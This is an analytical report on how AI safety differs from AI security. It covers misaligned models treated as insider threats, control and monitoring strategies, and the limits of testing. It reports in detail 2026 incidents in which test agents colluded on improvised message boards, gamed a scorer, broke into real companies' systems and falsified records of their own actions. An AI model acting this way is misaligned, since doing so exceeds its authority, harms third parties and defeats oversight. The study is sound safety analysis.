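The medical advice is a safety problem under each criterion, because nobody meant to harm the patient and the harm runs outward from the chatbot. The theft of the weights is a security problem under each, because an outsider deliberately harms the developer. If the thief then uses the weights to hurt other people, the direction criterion has to be applied again with the stolen copy as the system. The harm now runs outward, so this is a safety problem under that criterion, but the developer no longer controls the system.

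Like the hacked tank controller, the poisoned data and the hacked car each get one label under the intent criterion and two under the direction criterion. It is easy to switch between the two criteria by accident. Lin and colleagues call a car hijacking a security breach and the resulting crash a safety failure, but they define safety failures as unintended harms, so a crash the hacker wanted would not count. Their wording does fit engineering practice, since the people who design the brakes have to consider the crash whoever causes it.

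The criteria also classify accidental data contamination differently. If a hospital mislabels the X-rays it supplies, the intent criterion makes this a safety problem because nobody intends harm. Under the direction criterion, keeping the bad data out is still a security task because the data comes from outside, although "security" is an odd term for checking a hospital's labels.

The jailbreak and the request for help with a crime may come from equally malicious users, so the intent criterion treats them alike. The direction criterion separates them because only the jailbreaker has to defeat a guardrail. This difference might also affect liability in American courts. Qi and colleagues suggest that a company with no guardrails could be liable for harm its model does. If the company had followed best practice and a user still broke through, the attack might sever the causal link between the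 company and the harm. They warn that this law is unsettled and that the industry has no agreed best practice for stopping such attacks.

The request for help with a crime is also the only case in which the criteria give opposite answers. Calling it a security problem sends it to people who are good at keeping intruders out, but this case involves no intruder. Someone has to decide what the model should refuse and train it to refuse, and that work has come mostly from the safety community. But if the problem goes to people who measure average behaviour in ordinary use, they may underestimate a criminal who keeps trying after the model refuses.

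### When a jailbreak yields nothing dangerous

Researchers have disagreed about whether jailbreaks matter. Skeptics argue that in the familiar demonstration where someone gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, the explanation is naive and impractical, so the jailbreak endangers nobody.

Qi and colleagues answer from the point of view of security. The developer put the guardrail there to stop such answers, and its integrity is a critical property of the system. An attack that breaks it is therefore a security failure even if the output does little harm, just as a bank vault that anybody can open is a security failure even when it is empty. Researchers can study attacks on guardrails and defences against them without first estimating how much harm a particular answer might do. Qi and colleagues expect the harm to grow as models become more powerful, and they think this research will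 help prepare for it.

This argument shows that a jailbreak is a failure, but not how urgent it is to fix. That depends on what a person can learn from the model after getting past the guardrail, and the critics' case on this point has weakened since 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Harmful output is now harder to obtain, but users can sometimes still get it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

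Training and filters that jailbreaks can defeat still reduce accidental harm, so Qi and colleagues think the people who dismiss these measures are mistaken. A filter that a determined attacker can get around may still keep instructions for self-harm from a teenager who was not looking for them. Qi and colleagues recommend judging each measure separately for ordinary use and against attackers.

Some users are hard to classify under either test. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after users provoked it into posting abuse. Qi and colleagues cite Tay in discussing people who attack AI systems out of curiosity or for amusement. Such people are adversaries in the sense that they adapt to the defences they meet. If they mean no harm, however, the result is an accident under the intent criterion.

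### A proposal for a shared vocabulary

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues list a standard taxonomy of terms among the priorities in their July 2026 research agenda, *AI Security Priorities*. They note that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from cyberattacks or the implications of AI for national security. They fear that unclear terms keep researchers, funders and policymakers from working together.

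They began with five interviews, out of thirty people invited, and drew up 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met to add to the list. After the researchers had merged duplicates, the participants marked each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work. The team calculated cost-effectiveness as

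importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)),

which gives a project less credit if others are already working on the problem. The taxonomy came ninth in the published ranking by cost-effectiveness. It did not make the top ten for importance, where its average score was 15.2 and every project on the list scored at least 33.

The taxonomy's place in the top ten appears to depend on one person's mark. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted marks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The published average and standard deviations imply that ten people marked the taxonomy and only one gave it a 5, which supplied 100 of the 152 points behind the average. If that mark had been a 4, the average would have been 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness about 0.21 instead of 0.51, too low for the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their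 groups were small and that the converted scale may amplify extreme ratings.

For their own agenda, they adopt a definition of AI security that fits neither criterion neatly. It covers protecting model weights, containing AI agents that may be malicious, and judging whether models make cyberattacks more likely. The direction criterion would call the last of these safety. They propose surveys of how people use the terms, a review of ambiguous words in legislation, and a glossary that records where a term has several definitions. They also warn against standardising too early, because some disputes about terms reflect different assumptions or goals that a glossary cannot reconcile. Khlaaf's objection to counting alignment as safety is probably one of these disputes.

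## Misaligned AI as an adversary inside the system

Gekker and colleagues classify the containment of AI agents that may be malicious as AI security, whereas Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives, along with software bugs, as a cause of safety problems. Both groups could be describing the same model, and they can disagree about whether it is a safety or a security problem because the usual definitions assume that every adversary is outside the system.

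*Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017) follows a scheme by Axelrod that merges the intent and direction criteria. The paper explicitly assumes that any harm the system does to the world is accidental and that all malicious, intelligent adversaries belong to the world. The scheme has no place for a misaligned model that worked against its overseers, which would be an intelligent adversary belonging to the system.

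### One controller, three answers

In the earlier pressure tank example, the developer replaced the fixed limit with a model and trained it to keep the number of pressure alarms low. Suppose the model can also change settings on the plant's network and learned to reduce alarms by raising the pressure at which they sound. The tank then runs for months at a pressure that would once have set off the alarm, and eventually bursts.

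The burst is an accident if judged by its origin, because the developer merely chose a poor measure of low pressure, and the remedy is a better training goal. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of mistake a specification fault. A system with such a fault can comply with its written specification and still fail.

Suppose a model in training finds a way to silence an alarm, and when the engineers add a second alarm with its own threshold, the model finds a way to silence that one too. Its actions depend on the defences around it, as an adversary's do, whether or not it has anything like a wish to hurt people. The engineers then need the methods that security specialists developed for opponents who look for the weakest alarm.

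As with the Germanwings crash, the direction criterion gives an answer only after someone draws the system boundary. If the system is the controller, the harm runs outward to the workers, so this is a safety matter. If the system is the whole company, including its developers, workers and software, the harm starts and ends inside it, and the model is an insider, like an employee who misuses a login.

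### Its place in the fault classes

Avižienis and colleagues number their 31 classes of fault, and the first five cover software faults that people introduce during development. The controller could belong to any of these, depending on how its habit of moving the threshold arose:

- In classes 1 and 2, the developer did not realise that counting alarms would reward the model for moving the threshold.
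- In classes 3 and 4, the developer knew that the count was a crude measure but accepted it, perhaps because a better one would have delayed the launch.
- In class 5, a saboteur on the development team trained the model to move the threshold. This is malicious logic.

The finished weights could be identical in all these cases. The classes depend on what a person intended when introducing the fault, so an engineer who has only the model may be unable to tell sabotage from an oversight. The model's later behavior does not change its class.

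Its later actions do fit another part of the vocabulary, because a system can be an intruder. Avižienis and colleagues define intruders as malicious entities, "humans and other systems", that try to exceed their authority, and their examples include corrupt insiders and malicious software. But every malicious fault in their classification is human-made, and the malice belongs to the people who built the system or interacted with it. None of the 31 classes covers a system that acts maliciously although nobody meant it to. They predicted new forms of malicious fault, but expected these to come from "the dark side of human nature".

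The closest description is two faults in sequence. The poorly chosen goal is an internal, non-malicious fault of the AI system. The system's failure, a changed threshold, is then an external fault for the plant's network, much as the intruder's overlong message was.

### Its place in the SEMA grid

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet designed the SEMA grid to expose hidden differences like this. Placing the controller on it requires deciding where the system's boundary runs and whether a model's goals count as intentions.

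| Boundary | Only people's intentions count | The model's goals count too |
|---|---|---|
| Around the AI system | Accidental, outward, like the cracked pipe that leaks chlorine | Malicious, outward, like the deliberate release of chlorine |
| Around the rest of the plant, with the model outside | Accidental, inward, like the storm that fells the pylon | Malicious, inward, like the saboteur who fells it |
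| Around the whole company, with the model inside | Accidental, from one part to another | Malicious, from one part to another, like Indira Gandhi's bodyguards |

The same burst tank can fit in any of the grid's four cells, or in the bodyguards' awkward position. Two specialists may agree on every fact about it even if one calls it an accident and the other calls it an attack.

The best place to draw the system boundary depends on the job. People who train the model do best to treat it as the system, since they can change how it affects the world. People who protect the alarms and valves can place the model outside their boundary and treat its commands as untrusted input.

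### Sorting risks by who has bad intent

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by the defences that would work against them, a scheme that depends on neither the boundary nor the word "security". Those defences depend on which actor, if any, has bad intent, because stopping a hostile person and stopping a hostile AI system take different measures. The paper covers harms big enough to significantly damage humanity, involving AI systems that would match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

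| Area | What happens | Key driver of risk | At the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A dismissed worker tells the controller to overfill the tank |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | The controller raises the alarm threshold to improve its score |
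| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | The controller trusts a frozen sensor |
| Structural risks | Harm arises among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and the like | The controllers of a dozen plants all vent into one shared pipe, which bursts |

This is the intent criterion, extended so that an AI system can also have bad intent. If only people could have bad intent, misalignment and mistakes would fall into the same category, because the developer intended neither.

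The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They include a model with a learned "instinctive" bias, a model that training has taught to sincerely believe the developer is wrong about some harmful action, and a model that does harm without trying to hide it. Many such models would not adapt to defences, so "The AI is an adversary" describes only some of the cases in the misalignment column. The boundary is also hard to apply. Raising the threshold is a mistake if the controller's weights encode nothing about tanks bursting, and misalignment if they encode an accurate forecast of the burst, but the plant's records would look the same in both cases.

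Shah and colleagues do not claim that the risk areas are exclusive or complete. A misaligned system might, for instance, recruit a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the company, which would combine misalignment with misuse. They leave out structural risks because an AI developer can do little about them alone. They also leave out mistakes because they think testing and similar safety practices already make severe harm from human error extremely unlikely and should work as well on AI errors. They acknowledge that the safety record looks good partly because "severe harm" is a high bar.

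One proposed approach to misalignment has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that does not pursue misaligned goals. In case that fails, they also limit what the model can reach and monitor what it does. This second line draws heavily on computer security and treats the model as an untrusted insider. The approach therefore uses both safety and security methods, without having to settle which kind of problem misalignment is.

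### What officials mean by an insider

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that government agencies should treat their AI models as possible sources of insider risk. They base this argument on American security agencies' definitions of insiders, which long predate concerns about AI models.

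Definitions of insider threat do not require malice. In 2012 the National Insider Threat Task Force, a US government body, described the threat as an insider using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency includes careless people as well as those who act for personal benefit or out of a grievance. The memorandum reduces insider risk to authorised access to something important and actions that can damage national security.

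AI models increasingly have the access of an insider. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US military now runs AI models on classified networks, and that its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff create on the platform may handle the military's most sensitive unclassified data. They compare this access with that of Terry Childs, an engineer who had legitimate control of San Francisco's fibre-optic network and then denied the city control over parts of it.

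Pistillo and colleagues match harmful behaviour that researchers have seen in tests to existing official categories. If a model secretly reports its employer to outsiders, that could count as a leak. Tampering with its assigned task could count as sabotage, and copying out its own weights could count as theft. Officials call it a spill when a model reveals a secret by mistake.

The argument from the definitions is strong. They make the insider-risk programme responsible for both accidental spills and deliberate leaks, so an agency that follows them doesn't have to decide whether a model intended anything, a question that causes difficulty elsewhere.

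Most of the rules, however, refer to "a person" or define an insider as "personnel", so the programmes may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this gap may make models a higher risk than human staff, who are already covered. This is possible, but the memorandum gives no rates of harm for either group, and the comparison depends on more than whether a programme exists.

They also call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is true of the two elements of the definition, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it, but much less true of the remedies.

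### Can testing find an insider before release?

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) calls the same danger the "agentic insider threat". The survey classifies 116 papers on the security of agents built on large language models and records the attacker's position for each kind of threat. For the agentic insider threat, the entry is "None", because the misalignment emerges from training. Chu compares such an agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The employee seems loyal, passes audits and does valuable work, and goes wrong only in circumstances that the audits did not cover.

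Chu concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, because by definition such an agent behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only afterwards. As stated, this is true but uninformative, since any misaligned model that a test exposes falls outside the definition. A developer wants to know what share of misaligned models would pass the tests, and that does not follow from the definition.

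A model may pass its tests for several reasons, and they differ in how much testing can help. The tank's controller might behave well in summer and badly in frost, and a tester who chills the tank will find that problem. A model might also recognise that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness), which is much harder for testers to overcome. Or the model might change after its release, in which case there was no problem to find during testing.

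Chu's own recommendations are narrower than the claim. The survey divides the threat into dormant triggers, which stay inactive in the weights until some condition activates them, and drift, which builds up as an agent learns from its experience. Chu recommends adversarial training and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, against dormant triggers. Developers can do both before release, so the claim can apply at most to tests that look only at behaviour. Chu recommends watching the agent over many sessions to catch drift, and cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after roughly 1,000 interactions, a figure best read as an order of magnitude. But an agent that drifts after release was not hiding a flaw from its training, so it fits the definition poorly.

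The evidence is also indirect. Chu cites an empirical demonstration that the threat survives standard safety training, but the survey lists the same work among studies of backdoors, which someone installs on purpose. Such studies can show that hidden behaviour persists once it is present, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

The survey itself finds that monitoring does not detect dormant triggers, because nothing unusual happens until the trigger fires. This undermines Chu's inference that security should rely less on testing before release and more on monitoring afterwards, but it remains true that a model's good behaviour in tests does not prove that it is aligned. Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016) make a similar point about ordinary information systems in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*. Since nobody can know every attack strategy in advance,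 nobody can prove a system secure, and engineers aim for a level of confidence that they judge sufficient.

### The dispute over the word "adversary"

One objection to calling a model an adversary or an insider is that the words imply human motives. The insiders in the memorandum's list include spies and leakers, people with loyalties and grudges. A model has no debts or resentments of that kind, and an official looking for a traitor may overlook a badly chosen training goal that the developer could rewrite. The words can also shift blame by making the company sound like a victim, when the tank burst because the company rewarded the wrong thing and let the model change its own alarms.

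Critics can also point out that much of the evidence comes from contrived tests. Testers who give a model a strong goal, an obstacle and a chance to cheat learn what it can do, but much less about how often it would cheat in ordinary use. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in controlled adversarial settings does not necessarily carry over to deployment. The 2026 break-ins, in which AI agents under test got into real companies' systems, have weakened this objection, though they do not show conclusively what the agents were trying to do.

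Lin and colleagues would class misaligned AI as a safety problem, even if an advanced system pursued misaligned objectives with superhuman ability and did irreversible harm. When they apply the word "adversary" to safety, they put it in quotation marks and say that it is often complexity, uncertainty or an incomplete understanding of how the system will behave. On this view, a model that copies out its own weights because of a misaligned objective is a safety problem, while an employee who steals the weights is a security problem.

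Treating misalignment as a safety problem sends it to the people who can correct the training. But the example of Alice and Bob suggests that this classification is a poor guide to which tools to use. Eve defeated the checksum because she could recompute it, whatever her motives. Suppose the noise on the line came from a device that had learned to minimise Bob's complaints. The device might also learn to recompute the checksum, and Alice would then need a secret key. The choice between a checksum and a key depends on whether the source of the trouble adapts to the check. A misaligned model may arise without anyone intending it, as noise does, and still get around checks as Eve did.

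Defenders of the word "adversary" can reply that it is a worst-case assumption for designing defences and makes no claim about the model's character. A bank can likewise require two signatures on large withdrawals without accusing its cashiers of dishonesty. Shah and colleagues' second line of defence takes this approach by aiming to prevent severe harm even if the model is misaligned.

The reply has a simple mathematical basis. Let *L*(*d*, *a*) be the loss when the engineers have installed defences *d* and the model takes action *a* from the set *A* of actions open to it. Whatever probabilities describe the model's real behaviour,

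E[*L*(*d*, *a*)] ≤ max *L*(*d*, *a*), with the maximum taken over all *a* in *A*.

If the defences keep the harm from the model's worst possible action tolerable, the average harm is also tolerable, because an average cannot exceed its largest value. The engineers therefore do not need to know whether the model is scheming, confused or well aligned.

The guarantee covers only the actions that the engineers thought to include in *A*, and a capable model might find one they missed. A model that can do nothing dangerous may also be unable to do much that is useful. There may be no adequate defence against a sufficiently capable model. Shah and colleagues therefore plan for the abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and put off the problem of more powerful systems.

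The inequality also holds for a harmless model, so planning for the worst case is not evidence that misalignment is likely. Readers can easily forget this when a diagram lists "The AI is an adversary" as a key driver of risk without marking it as an assumption. A funder deciding how much to spend on misalignment needs a separate estimate of its probability.

### Where the comparison with a human insider breaks down

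Unlike a human insider, an AI model can run as many copies at once, so switching off the copy that misbehaved leaves the others running with the same weights. Having many copies also helps the defender. A flaw that investigators find in one copy is present in all of them, and a corrected set of weights can replace every copy. Investigators can also put a copy back in the same situation many times to see how often it does the same thing, which is impossible with a human suspect.

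Copies also tend to go wrong together, which undermines a standard defence against insiders. Suppose a plant requires two people to approve any change to an alarm, and one employee in a thousand would approve a dangerous change. If the two employees decide independently, both will approve it with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If the two approvers are copies of one model that always make the same choice from the same information, the probability is 1/1,000, and the second approval adds nothing. Real copies may differ somewhat, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and each copy may have seen different documents. Using models from different developers should help, but only to the extent that they do not share flaws. Chu reports a related effect in attacks on groups of agents. In one study, a doctored image given to one agent spread from agent to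 agent and corrupted more than a million others. Mixing different families of model makes such spreading harder.

Threats also work differently on a model than on a human insider. A clerk who considers selling secrets risks prison and the loss of a career, but a model faces neither. The threat of shutdown can deter a model only if it has a goal that shutdown would frustrate, and even then the model may learn to be careful rather than honest. The closest equivalent to punishment is further training, which changes the model's weights directly. Shah and colleagues warn that this can also backfire, because a model trained on the verdicts of its monitoring system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

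Developers, however, can read all of a model's weights and record its internal activity while it works, which no employer can do with an employee. Understanding the record is harder. Chu describes a study in which simple detectors, reading the internal activity of agents, identified secret cooperation between them perfectly when it was of a kind the detectors had been trained on. Their accuracy dropped substantially on unfamiliar kinds. Investigators of a human suspect have no such recording, but they start with a good idea of why people steal.

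## The 2026 agent break-ins: fault or attack?

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

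### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack a piece of software through one stated weakness. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95% of the agents that later joined the break-in ran on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

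Many of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI had not meant them to be. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to get a passing score, and on 8 July some began leaving one another messages through a shared service. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also got out to the internet, where they found Hugging Face users' logins. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own code inside its live data-processing service, obtained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copied private data and four private code repositories.

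Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer (the program that marks the test) would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way, so they set out to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not implemented any check on how flags were obtained, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag.

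### Read as an accident

An accident investigator would ask what started the sequence and why no barrier stopped it. The impossible tasks are an obvious place to begin. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The chance that a task came up there was therefore higher for the unsolved tasks than for the other 700 by a factor of

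(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Training had also taught the research model to get around obstacles. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as the run went on. The tank controller that learned to raise its alarm threshold had the same kind of badly specified goal.

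OpenAI had removed some barriers on purpose. In its preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Without these, the test depended heavily on the sandbox and on people noticing when agents got out of it.

People noticed the agents' behaviour several times. An agent posted a request for help to other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic took down the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these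 missed signals, while *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, treats the case as a failure of incident response. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That explanation is hard to accept because more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

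The events after the rebuild are the hardest to explain as an accident. OpenAI closed the routes that the agents had used, much as an engineer replaces a corroded relay, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again by a different route. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the research model had gone through training while the earlier message board existed, and OpenAI thinks that training probably made the model more likely to think of starting a new one. The agents also told each other where the gaps were, assigned each other work and passed on their notes when they were about to stop running. Random attempts by tens of thousands of agents could explain how they found a gap, but not this coordination.

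### Read as an intrusion

An intrusion investigator would ask who got in, what access they had, what they wanted and who was harmed. The agents adapted to the defences they met, as an adversary does. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent, it found a way past them.

It is harder to say who planned the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments for the wider cheating effort but did little to organise the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents coordinated. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Some took on work that could not improve their own scores, and in their reasoning they described it as helping their "peers".

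The accounts also differ on the agents' objective. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. This split is rough because the two motives overlap and the investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully. The motive matters to a defender because an intruder who wants answers will go where the answers are, while one who wants to fool the scorer may also attack the systems that run the test.

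Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They read samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, which is enough to show that such reasoning was common but not how common. One agent wrote that the attack was out of scope and then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. This picture of what the agents knew differs from the account in Fortune (2026), which reported in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

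Even if Carreira's remark is right, it does not make the break-in an accident. The worker who silenced the tank's alarm acted deliberately but did not mean the tank to burst. Deliberately reading private data without permission, by contrast, itself harms confidentiality, whatever the purpose. But the outage of 4 July was a side effect of heavy traffic. So one batch of OpenAI's agents caused harm by accident and a later batch caused it on purpose, if a model's goals count as purposes.

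Agents also falsified entries in the records of their own actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Their reasoning was almost always about the automated scorer, although the same behavior in a human intruder would look like an attempt to hide from investigators. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests.

An intrusion investigation that ends once it has identified the intruder can end too early. OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. But on 19 July, before the shutdown, agents running on a different internal model had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain control of the shared service. Removing one model would have left the impossible tasks and badly chosen rewards in place for the next model.

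The distinction affects how far to trust the investigation. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A safety investigator would treat these problems as faults in a tool, while a security investigator would also worry that the model was misleading them deliberately. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it lied to them.

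Their inquiry mostly covered what the agents did and why. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work, so the accident interpretation relies on OpenAI's own account for these points. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine both questions after such incidents.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had got in. The account describes an "intrusion" by an "attacker" that used an autonomous agent system. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It guessed that the agents ran on either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses suggest misuse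 by a person, and the company evidently did not discover from its log of more than 17,000 events that the cause was a test gone wrong.

OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating an alert on its own network, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, so the companies were probably investigating the same event. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) calls the event an "accidental attack", which fits both sides. Under the direction criterion, it was a safety failure at OpenAI, because the harm ran outward from its system, and a security failure at Hugging Face, because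 the harm ran inward to its system.

Learning the cause would not have changed the urgent repairs, since a stolen credential needs replacing whoever holds it. But it did change what Hugging Face could expect next, because OpenAI could switch its agents off, while an unknown attacker might come back at any time.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test in an outside company's environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest case dated from April, and two of the three organisations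 had not noticed the access, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

An accident explains more of the Anthropic case than of the OpenAI case. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming a "configuration error" that left the internet connection open. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports that the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner and denied that the models had deliberately tried to escape. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, nevertheless wrote that the models "broke out", which suggests a barrier that the misconfigured tests did not have.

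The open connection explains how the models could reach the three organisations, but not why they entered their systems. A model told to attack a practice target might have thought a real one was part of the exercise, which Shah and colleagues would call a mistake. If its reasoning showed that it knew the target was real, they would call it misalignment. Three incidents in 141,000 runs also don't show how rarely a model would do this when it had the chance, because a model in an isolated run has no chance to do it.

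### Words and remedies

OpenAI (2026) first described the Hugging Face break-in as a "security incident during model evaluation". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

| Who and when | Words | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | "intrusion", "the actor" | Closed the flaws, replaced credentials, told law enforcement |
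| OpenAI, 21 July | "security incident" | Stopped the test, cut network access, locked away the research model |
| Anthropic, 30 July | "unauthorized access", "configuration error" | Suspended cyber tests, notified the organisations, strengthened controls |
| OpenAI, 26 August | "misaligned" | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training, new rules for escalating alerts |

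OpenAI's vocabulary and its remedies both widened as the investigation went on. This does not show that the wording determined the remedies, since a company can cut a network connection in an hour but may need weeks to work out what a training run taught a model. Nor did the label "malfunction" imply a mild response. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, uses that word for Anthropic's case and records a temporary halt in training.

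The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, chose the phrase "unsanctioned agent behaviour" for its incident report on cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues cite that report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. "Unsanctioned" means only that nobody gave permission, so investigators can use it before they know whether an incident is a fault or an attack.

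CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and promises a single response procedure that names the teams responsible and who may stop a test. When the systems that monitor models' reasoning raise a serious alert, the safety, security and research teams now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. If that rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff would have had to show that the alarm was false to let the test continue.

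## Estimating the probability of failure

OpenAI worked out what had gone wrong in the Hugging Face break-in after it happened. Safety engineers also try to estimate in advance how often a system will fail and how much harm those failures will cause. They developed their methods for machines whose parts wear out. These methods work less well for software, and even less well for trained models.

### From hazard to target

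Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which lists a system's hazards and rates each for severity and likelihood. Khlaaf's version for AI follows MIL-STD-882E, a US Department of Defense standard that rates severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible) and likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In one of Khlaaf's examples, a program for detecting skin cancer was trained on data that represent some groups poorly, so it may miss cancers on darker skin. This hazard is rated 2B, meaning critical and probable. Engineers then add measures against the hazards and rate them again, until no unacceptable risk remains. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate likelihood for a trained model, so the B is an analyst's opinion.

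Tolerable risk is the risk that people are prepared to accept, and it depends on severity. Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, found that aviation, space, railways and several other industries all set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity. In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

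Suppose the owner of the pressure tank will accept one burst in 20,000 years. The pump drives the pressure too high about once in ten years, and the tank then bursts unless a relief valve opens. The relief system may therefore fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005.

The electronics standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a target range for how often a protective function may fail.

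| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

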